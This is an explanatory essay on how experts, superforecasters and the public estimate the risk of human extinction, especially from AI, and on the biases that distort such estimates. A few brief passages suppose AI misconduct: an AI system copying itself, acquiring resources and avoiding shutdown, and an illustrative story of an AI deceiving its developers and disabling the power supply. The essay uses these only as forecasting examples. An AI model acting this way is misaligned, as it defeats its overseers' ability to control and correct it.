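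Other research makes low rates harder to interpret. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bonds around 30 releases of AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Under the simple theory, yields would have risen if investors had taken these releases as a sign of faster growth or greater danger.

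Taken literally, the theory implies that the average release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these changes seem surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. For example, AI might enrich shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model like this, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.

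Fear of a survivable catastrophe could also push interest rates in the opposite direction from fear of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi note that a safe bond is especially valuable if it still pays out when everyone is poorer, so fear of such a disaster can lower rates. After extinction, the bond is worthless. If investors fear both, the two effects could partly cancel out.

Modest risks would be hard to detect in interest rates in any case. A 1% chance of extinction spread over 25 years would add only 0.04 percentage points to the yearly rate, less than half the fall that Andrews and Farboodi measured on some bonds. At best, interest rates could show that investors expect something drastic.

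### Scoring earlier events

Forecasters can also be tested on events that would come before extinction and leave people alive to score the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of this kind, though they warn that a question can be precise and still fail to measure what it is meant to. When they wrote, the Metaculus community gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The criterion was performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought was far too narrow.

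A bet made in August 2026 uses a broader measure, US economic output per person. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it will not. The bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%, and whichever side wins should be able to collect.

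Such a bet tests only part of a forecast of extinction. Suppose two forecasters give explosive growth a 20% chance. One thinks extinction would follow in 1% of those cases and the other in 50%. Their estimates of extinction by this route are 0.2% and 10%, yet they get the same score on growth. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) describes useful proxies for long-run outcomes as elusive. An event closer to extinction, such as an AI system seizing control of a country, would be more informative, but it would also be rarer and might come too late for anyone to use the lesson.

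### How much of the problem comes from extinction

Over short periods, forecasters can have just as little evidence about a survivable disaster. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance that it will not happen in the next century. If it doesn't, a forecaster who gave the right probability will have almost the same record as one who said zero, whether the disaster would have killed a million people or everyone.

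The Brier score also does little to encourage honesty about small risks that people would survive. A forecaster who thinks a risk is 1% but reports 0% worsens her expected score only from 0.0099 to 0.01. If she thinks the risk is 10%, reporting 0% worsens it from 0.09 to 0.10, and she faces a one in ten chance that the disaster will happen and show her forecast was wrong. Extinction removes both the penalty and the chance of exposure, so it harms scoring most when the risk is large.

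## What experts and skilled forecasters said when asked

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction after the event, but researchers can ask many well-informed people the same precise question and compare their answers. If the answers are close together, or move closer as people exchange arguments, that is some reason to take them seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) partly to find out whether this happens.

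Earlier estimates were hard to compare because they were often for different events. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, had published a personal estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within about a century. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist and one of the XPT's organisers, said that published definitions of AI risk ranged from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction. His team spent about six months writing its own definitions. In the XPT, a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

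The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. The institute's summaries differ on which group had 89 members. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, puts the number of superforecasters at 80 but lists forecasts from 88 of them, so they must have been the larger group.

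Participants first gave their probabilities without seeing anyone else's. They then discussed the questions in teams, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so the two groups could argue. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and revised again. Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection of 45 shorter-range ones, and wrote down their reasons. Karger thinks they produced more than five million words.

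The institute could reward accuracy on questions that would soon have answers. For questions about dates after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting each other's forecasts. It also gave prizes for written arguments that persuaded others and improved their forecasts.

### Do people disagree more about extinction?

The table gives the median probabilities for 2100. In the first row, "experts" means all the experts who took part, and in the other rows it means specialists in that row's risk.

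| Cause | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Ratio | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 20% | 9% | 2.2 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 2 | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

Across all causes, experts thought a catastrophe was about twice as likely as superforecasters did, and extinction six times as likely. The gap in percentage points was smaller for extinction (5 points) than for catastrophe (11 points). Ratios are the better measure for small risks, since someone who moves from 1% to 6% has changed her mind far more than someone who moves from 50% to 55%.

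The growing ratio could be simple arithmetic. The probability of extinction is roughly the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the catastrophe goes on to kill nearly everyone. If two groups disagree about both, the ratios multiply. The medians imply that experts expected about 30% of catastrophes to end in extinction, and superforecasters about 11%. That is a ratio of 2.7, which turns 2.2 into 6. (Group medians don't have to multiply neatly like one person's estimates, so these are rough figures.)

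The same calculation gives different results for AI and nuclear weapons. For AI, the groups gave similar estimates of the share of catastrophes that would end in extinction (25% for experts and 18% for superforecasters). They disagreed mostly about whether a catastrophe would happen at all, so most of the dispute would remain even if humanity were certain to survive. For nuclear weapons, the estimates were 7% and 2%, and this difference accounts for most of the gap between the groups' extinction forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they disagreed more about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would cool the planet, than about the chance of nuclear conflict.

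Small probabilities don't always produce large disagreements. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, far below any figure in the table. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander noted that the groups also broadly agreed about global warming and about how often the World Health Organization would declare emergencies. Forecasters had past data or tested models for all of these.

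Where they had neither, the ratio of the specialists' median to the superforecasters' was often largest for the smallest probabilities. This table shows the ratios.

| Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 35 | 7 | 6 |
| AI extinction | 200 | 37 | 8 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nuclear extinction | 20 | 12 | 7 |

We can separate the effect of extinction from the effect of low probability by comparing two events that superforecasters thought equally improbable. They gave a 0.01% chance to both an AI catastrophe by 2030, which most of humanity could survive, and nuclear extinction by 2050. AI specialists' estimate for the first was 35 times as high, and nuclear specialists' estimate for the second was 12 times as high. So forecasters can disagree at least as much about a survivable event as about extinction, if the event is improbable enough and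 they have no past cases to start from. The exact ratios deserve little weight because only about 30 AI specialists and 13 nuclear specialists answered.

The institute's funders worried that public discussion of engineered diseases might spread dangerous information, so the institute asked about them only in a survey after the tournament. Superforecasters' answers in that survey add up to a 1.8% chance of a biological catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.012% chance of extinction, so they evidently expected humanity to survive almost any such catastrophe.

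### Why months of debate changed few minds

The two groups were still far apart when the tournament ended. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. In the comments, some participants blamed the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for a reply, and by then he had forgotten the details. Another thought written comment threads were a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects and would have preferred calls. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whom Alexander quotes, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Many of his colleagues regarded recent progress in AI as hype, and he never found a way to get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

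The institute tested the complaint about format in a second study, which brought together 22 people to work only on AI. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all of the worried participants were experts. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the study. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the worried group gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. In the interview, Karger put the groups' estimates at 25% and 0.1% and said he saw very little convergence. He thinks most participants understood the other side's arguments by the end, and he knows of no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

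The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. The best crux closed, on average, about one percentage point of a gap of about 25. One reason is that people often think the evidence that would move them is unlikely to appear. For example, sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if independent testers concluded that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they gave this only a 1% chance of happening by 2030, so on average they expected it to add less than 0.01 percentage points to their estimate.

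The groups agreed more closely on other questions. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years, and the worried group gave 40%. Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about timing. That may be partly right, but the 1,000-year question also covered disasters that killed only half of humanity and left the rest much worse off, so some of the agreement may come from the broader definition.

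A survey after the XPT gives some support to Karger's view. Hadshar reports that superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% in general, and at 1% if AI that could replace human labour arrived by 2070. Experts' estimates were 2% and 6%. Assuming the same arrival date reduced the ratio between the two groups' estimates only from about nine to six. When the deadline for extinction was also moved to 2200, superforecasters gave 3% and experts 7%, a ratio of just over two.

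The organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), suggest another explanation for the stalemate in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*: people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are less likely to be embarrassed by the outcome. As evidence, they report that participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. The explanation would apply to any forecast for 2100, since few participants expect to be scored on it, but someone who gives a low probability of extinction has no risk of being embarrassed if it happens.

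### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers (the total seems to count each date separately). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and much better than educated members of the public. But both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

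| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. For example, experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The AI results alone are therefore not enough to show that experts were the better forecasters.

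Individual participants were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about improbable events that didn't happen or trends that continued. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts. It may have been slightly more accurate than the rule that predicted no change, but it was no more accurate than the rule that extended the trend.

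The researchers then compared participants' accuracy with their views about existential risk and found that all the correlations were close to zero. This weakens the argument that the superforecasters' 1% is more credible than the experts' 6% because superforecasters are better at forecasting. It also weakens the argument that the most worried participants deserve more trust because they understand AI better.

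The missing correlation does not show that forecasting skill is useless for predicting extinction, because testing that would require knowing which extinction estimates were right. It also does not show that the two groups are equally close to the truth, since one of them must be further away. The test was weak because worried and unworried participants gave similar answers to many of the short-range questions. The results could therefore do little to show which group was more accurate. More of the institute's questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

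### Percentages or odds?

Karger says that most forecasting research has used questions with true probabilities between 20% and 80%, and that nobody yet knows how to collect good forecasts of very small probabilities. The institute's survey of 912 college graduates showed how large this problem could be. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction by AI.

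In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of low probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Extinction by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

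Neither set of answers looks reliable. The odds of 1 in 15 million are about 600 times lower than the risk that both XPT groups gave to natural causes alone. The percentages are suspect too, because people may treat 1% as the smallest answer they can give. In the institute's public survey on nuclear weapons, the median for extinction was 1% by both 2030 and 2050, although 20 more years should add some risk.

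The second group of questions used odds and also came with examples of very rare events, which may have lowered the answers whatever the format. A reader commenting on the announcement proposed testing this by showing one group examples like the institute's, written as percentages, and another group more ordinary examples, such as the chance of rolling a five, written as odds. If the group shown odds still gave lower answers, the rare examples could not be the reason.

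Nobody has shown that experts or superforecasters are as easily swayed. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect on them because many experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that even a much smaller effect could matter. If the format changed the experts' answers by a factor of only 100, their 3% for AI would become 0.03%. The graduates also gave much lower odds for a survivable catastrophe, so the effect is not confined to extinction.

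### Who agrees to forecast the end of the world?

Researchers already rely on the XPT. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy treated its forecasts as the best available estimates of the risk of biological catastrophe. He warned that they could be wrong and that the two groups disagreed substantially. If the experts' estimates are too high because of how the institute recruited them, anyone who uses those estimates will overstate the danger.

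About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can, and many of them regard existential risk as a priority. The organisers advertised the tournament on the movement's forum in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, with a form that asked applicants for their views on existential risk. Using a median limits the effect of a few extreme answers, but it doesn't correct for recruiting mostly from people who are already worried.

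Dropouts may have added to the effect. About 51% of experts left before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One reader argued that superforecasters already see themselves as people who enter forecasting tournaments, while experts have to make an unusual choice to spend months debating the end of the world. The experts who stayed might therefore be more open to unusual beliefs. The reader suggested giving participants personality tests and adding a comparison group of academics who work on other subjects.

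There is some evidence against a general bias toward exaggerating danger. Experts' figure for natural extinction was no higher than superforecasters'. Ord, whose views are influential among effective altruists, put the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1%, whereas the nuclear specialists gave 0.55% for extinction alone. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats. This could reflect a shared view of how fragile the world is, which would explain why evidence about AI changed so few minds.

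Superforecasters are also a selected group, chosen for their accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics, where expecting little change is often right. That habit could mislead them about a technology that departs from past trends.

People with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates. Hadshar reports that the five AI experts who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction by AI, compared with 3% for all AI experts. The 16 best superforecasters gave 0.088%. But superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting each other. They are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may know one another's opinions without knowing more about extinction.

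A later panel on nuclear risk showed the same main pattern. For *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, the institute asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The experts gave 5%, well above the superforecasters' figure and half the public's, according to Pax sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*. No comparable panel seems to have published a new estimate of the chance of human extinction in 2025 or 2026, so the XPT's 2022 figures are still the main ones.

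### Could both groups be too optimistic?

The XPT's extinction figures understate existential risk because they exclude a permanent collapse that spared 5,000 people and a future in which AI systems kept humanity alive but powerless. Ord's estimate of one in six includes such outcomes, so part of the gap between it and the experts' 6% comes from the difference in definitions.

McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts did. But he saw only a small part of the tournament. Other forecasters with strong records, including the group Samotsvety, have given higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guesses that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the question and knew more about the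 technology, but warns that the two groups' forecasts are hard to compare directly.

The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2023, forecasters on Metaculus had raised their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15%. But when the institute went back to a few XPT participants in May 2023, most kept their original forecasts. Alexander considered several ways the tournament might have gone wrong, including poor incentives, and decided the disagreement was real. After reading the results, he lowered his own estimate of extinction by AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%.

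He doubted that faster progress alone would change the superforecasters' minds, because most already expected general AI by 2100. The follow-up survey supports him, since they put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% even when told to assume that such AI would arrive by 2070. For a figure near Alexander's to be right, they would have to be wrong about what the technology could do to people as well as when it will arrive.

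## How imagination fails in both directions

Nobody in the XPT had seen a technology kill everyone, so their estimates depended partly on what they could imagine. People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. For example, more English words have R as their third letter than start with R, but most people think the opposite because it is easier to think of words by their first letter.

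The same habit distorts judgements of risk. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes a 1978 experiment in which people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. They overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. A follow-up study found that these mistakes correlated with the deaths reported in two newspapers, at 0.85 and 0.89.

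People have no memories to draw on when they judge the probability of an event that nobody has lived through. They may conclude that it is improbable because they can't think of an example, or that it is probable because they have just watched a film about it.

### When a danger seems too strange to happen

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". The remark comes from his foreword to *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the American failure to foresee Japan's attack in 1941, and is reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). A danger that planners have never seriously considered looks strange, so they think it is improbable and never seriously consider it. Schelling thought that the attack was improbable mainly because war with the United States was improbable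 too, and that once Japan had decided on war, attacking the fleet in Hawaii was hardly reckless.

Pearl Harbor is a persuasive example partly because we know it happened. Yudkowsky reports an experiment about a city that had not hired anyone to watch a drawbridge, which could become blocked and cause a flood. Among people who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood was too unlikely to justify precautions. Among those who also knew that a flood had followed, 57% thought it had been so likely that the city was negligent. Planners have also dismissed many strange dangers that never materialised, but historians rarely write about those. Schelling's argument is a good reason to examine an unfamiliar danger, but not to think it probable.

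The philosopher Günther Anders thought modern technology had made the problem worse. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), he argued that people can now produce things whose effects they cannot imagine, and he called this difference the Promethean gap. A person may be able to picture and grieve one death, but nobody can do the same for the 100,000 deaths that a single bomb can cause. Anders concluded that people have a duty to stretch their imaginations. His argument is philosophical rather than experimental, and it concerns how well people grasp a disaster more than how likely they think it is.

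Research on floods gives some support to both men. Many people who live on flood plains refuse insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily. A 1962 study suggested that they treat the largest flood they remember as the worst that could happen. Dams can add to the problem by preventing small floods. People then feel safe and take fewer precautions, so the rare large flood does enough damage to raise the yearly average. Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the risk of extinction for the same reason, since humanity has never experienced it. His suggestion goes beyond the flood research, which studied a danger that had often occurred before, even if not to the same people.

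### What a list leaves out

People can overlook missing possibilities even when they have a list in front of them. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied this using a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the reasons a car might fail to start into branches. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of 100 failures belonged on each branch. Some saw a version missing three of the named branches, so they should have counted those failures under "all other problems".

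When the tree was shortened, people moved very few of the missing failures to "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree put about 8 failures in 100 in that category. Students who saw one of the shortened trees should have put 47 there, judging by the full tree, but put only 14. Car mechanics added about half as many failures as they should have. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a cause more weight when it appeared as two branches instead of one.

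A forecaster with a list of threats to humanity could make the same mistake and assign too little probability to threats that nobody has thought of. But poor imagination may not be the only reason. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) also tested two other explanations, that people trust the list to be complete and that they are unsure which branch a missing cause belongs on. Someone who trusts a list of extinction risks because experts compiled it could overlook missing threats without any failure of imagination.

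People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. Yudkowsky points out that extinction is such an event, because any one of several causes would be enough. Someone who considers ten independent dangers one at a time, each with a 5% chance, may not notice that the chance of at least one happening is about 40%.

Hope can make a danger look smaller as well. In an experiment on technologies such as nuclear power, people who learned something that made the benefits look smaller also judged the risks to be greater, although they had learned nothing about the risks. Yudkowsky once expected greater benefits from AI than from any other technology and did not worry about it. After he studied AI in detail, he still expected it to bring the largest benefits, but it had also become his greatest worry. The same effect may lead people who dislike a technology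 to exaggerate its dangers.

### Numbers too large to feel

In one experiment, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People were only a little more sensitive to scale when human lives were at risk. In another study Yudkowsky cites, when the stated risk from drinking water rose 600-fold, the amount people would pay to remove it rose by a factor of four, from $3.78 to $15.23.

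These experiments measured how much people cared about a harm, not how likely they thought it was. Someone who would pay the same to prevent a million deaths as a billion might still estimate the probability of each correctly. But indifference to scale could affect forecasts indirectly if people studied the larger danger no more than the smaller one.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order. Those who did then chose which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original version of the question, thought the second difference was much greater because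 only extinction removes humanity's whole future. The table shows how many people chose the second difference.

| Version of the question | British participants | US participants |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
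| People die, but survivors' descendants would have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries, which suggests that many people had not thought about the distant future until reminded. Schubert and colleagues also surveyed people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who answered the version without the reminder, 24 said that the last step was greater.

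The majority did not necessarily make a mistake. A person can understand that extinction would prevent all future lives and still care mainly about the people it would kill. The experiment also doesn't show whether people misjudge the probability of extinction, since Schubert and colleagues didn't ask participants to estimate it.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely extinction is. The median estimate for roughly the next century was 5% in two US samples and 15% in a Chinese one, although the difference between the countries was not statistically significant. The US figure is close to the XPT experts' 6%, and the Chinese figure is higher, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people dismiss extinction because it has never happened. But Coleman and colleagues warn that answers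 may depend heavily on the wording. In an earlier survey that asked about time frames, only 3.1% of people expected extinction within 100 years.

Two of their experiments suggest that opinions on the subject are not very firm. In one, participants said how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should become society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Other participants first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and their median answer for extinction was 9.5%. Comparing the two disasters evidently made the larger one seem more serious. Even so, these participants gave extinction no more priority over healthcare or education than the others did.

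In the other experiment, some participants took a lesson of 10 to 15 minutes on multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, with examples such as a volcanic eruption. Coleman and colleagues expected the lesson to make people give extinction more priority, but it did not. The median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5% among those who took the lesson and 12% among those who did not. The lesson may have made people more careful, or its examples may have drawn their attention to small probabilities. Either way, people probably had little basis for their estimates if a short lesson could more than halve the median.

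### When a scenario is too easy to picture

A detailed story can make an event seem more likely even though each added detail makes it less so. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters at a conference, and published the results in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group gave an average estimate of 0.14% for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average estimate of 0.47% for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow.

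This is a mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy, because relations could also break down without an invasion. The invasion probably made the story more convincing by giving the two countries a reason to fall out. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted herself, and a forecaster who had seen both might have noticed the problem.

Business students who were about to fly to Bangkok made a similar mistake with insurance. Some said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance for the flight home, others for both flights, and others for the entire trip. The average offers were $17.19, $13.90 and $7.44, so people offered the least for the policy that covered the most.

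Neither experiment was about extinction, but readers could make the same mistake about a story in which an AI deceives its developers, copies itself and disables the power supply. They may think this particular disaster more likely than "a disaster caused by AI", which includes it. Detailed reassurance can mislead in the same way. Yudkowsky imagines someone who says not to worry about war with nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules), because a United Nations commission will develop it first and control it until a reliable defence exists. Each added detail makes the plan sound more convincing but also gives it another way to fail.

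Spelling out several scenarios can also raise the total probability people assign to them. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock described exercises in which experts considered possible futures for Canada and Japan, then worked through more detailed versions of each. These futures covered every outcome and did not overlap, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%, but after the experts worked through the details, the total was well above that. Open-minded experts, who were generally better forecasters, inflated their estimates the most, apparently because they could see merit in so many scenarios.

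For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that Quebec stays in Canada and 30% that it leaves. She then imagines three ways it could leave and gives them 20%, 15% and 15%, which brings her total to 120%. She can divide everything by 1.2 to get back to 100%, but the chance that Quebec leaves is then 42%, up from her original 30%. She can't tell from the arithmetic whether the three stories reminded her of real possibilities or only impressed her.

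People in the fault-tree experiment also gave more weight to causes that someone had described, so they neglected the causes missing from the list. In Tetlock's exercises, the same effect led people to give the described futures too much weight. Asking a single question about human extinction may therefore produce a lower estimate than asking about ten causes and adding up the answers, and neither estimate is necessarily right.

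Fear can also make people less sensitive to probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked how much people would pay to avoid a 1% or a 99% chance of a painful shock. The median offers were $7 and $10. To avoid the same chances of a $20 fine, people offered $1 and $18. Someone terrified of extinction might similarly react to a one in a million risk of it much as they would to a one in a hundred risk. Like the experiment with birds, this one measured how strongly people responded, not how likely they thought the outcome was.

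### What people learn from fiction

Stories about artificial beings that destroy humanity are older than computers. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers revolt and kill almost everyone. Yudkowsky complains that journalists writing about AI mention the *Terminator* films as if they were historical cases. He thinks people know the films are fiction but still use them as a starting point.

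His evidence comes from experiments on anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects an estimate. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. If an obviously random number can have this effect, a two-hour film could plausibly have a larger one, but the experiments tested only numbers, and no participant estimated the chance of extinction.

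Fiction can also make people feel too safe. The heroes of a film usually save the world, and a story in which everyone dies without warning is hard to turn into a film. People may therefore neglect dangers that would make a dull film, which Bostrom calls good-story bias. Others may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like science fiction. Yudkowsky replies that a bad novel about an asteroid would be no evidence about how often asteroids hit Earth. A forecaster likewise has to judge the danger from AI on other grounds, whether or not a film has depicted it.

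### Forgetting that people adapt

A danger is often easier to picture than the many small things people would do about it. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed far fewer people. Farmers had already begun to plant new varieties of wheat, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Ehrlich knew about the new varieties but doubted they would spread fast enough.

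One famous failure can't show how often forecasters make this mistake, but it does suggest a way to check stories about extinction. The writer has to explain how the danger would reach people on remote islands, in submarines and in Antarctic research stations, and why none of them could protect themselves. A writer who describes only what happens in large cities has described a catastrophe without showing that it would kill everyone, and the reader may not notice the omission.

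Forecasters can also be too confident in human countermeasures. If seven safeguards are all necessary and each has a 90% chance of working, the chance that they all work is 48%. Yudkowsky notes that people tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen.

### Which error is larger?

Woocher (2008), then at the United States Institute of Peace, reviewed the psychology of early warnings and suggested that the direction of the error depends on a person's job. He concluded that analysts who give warnings will tend to overestimate risks, while policymakers will tend to resist preventive action because they would rather risk a larger loss later than accept a certain, smaller one now. If he is right, governments could do too little about a risk even though their advisers exaggerate it. He based his conclusion on general research on bias, not on a count of warnings about extinction.

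A similar division may have affected the XPT. People who work on existential risk spend years developing detailed scenarios, which could inflate their estimates. Superforecasters who regarded AI progress as hype may not have examined those scenarios closely enough to learn from them. Both effects would widen the gap between the groups, but neither shows which group was closer to the truth.

People are often tempted to look for bias only in others. Yudkowsky cites experiments on gun control and affirmative action in which people who knew more about politics were more likely to reject evidence against their own side, because they were better at finding faults in it. He warns that any uncomfortable idea, true or false, will resemble at least one known bias.

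These errors therefore have no fixed direction, though a forecaster can often predict which way she will err on a particular question. She is more likely to guess too low if she considers an unfamiliar danger without asking how it could happen, and too high if she has just read one vivid account of it. She can estimate the chance of survival as well as the chance of extinction, and describe the routes to each in equal detail. If the two estimates imply widely different risks of extinction, she should report a range.

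Most of the same errors would occur if the technology threatened a disaster that humanity could survive. The experiments on cars, floods and diplomatic relations involved events that people live through, and the United States recovered from Pearl Harbor. Before a new technology has caused any disaster, people would have no more experience of it killing a billion people than of it killing everyone. The two cases differ after the first disaster, which survivors would remember, making it easy for them to picture another. That would correct an estimate that had been too low, but it might also make them exaggerate the chance of a repeat.

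Yudkowsky suspects that the threat of extinction also has its own effect on how people think. He has noticed that people who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris can discuss the end of humanity calmly, as if it belonged to myth or fiction. He admits that this is only an anecdote, and later experiments on extinction don't settle whether the threat changes people's forecasts. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups the same account of a new technology, except that everyone dies in one version and a tenth of humanity survives in the other. They could then ask both groups how likely the earlier steps were, such as the technology escaping human control. Because those steps are identical in both versions, any consistent difference between the answers would come from the threat of extinction.

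## How a historical analogy becomes a forecast

A forecaster who doesn't trust her imagination can start from something that happened. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team that was designing a course on decision-making for Israeli high schools. He asked each member how long their proposal to the Ministry of Education would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked a colleague who knew the field how similar teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. He thought this team was probably worse than average, and it ended up taking eight years.

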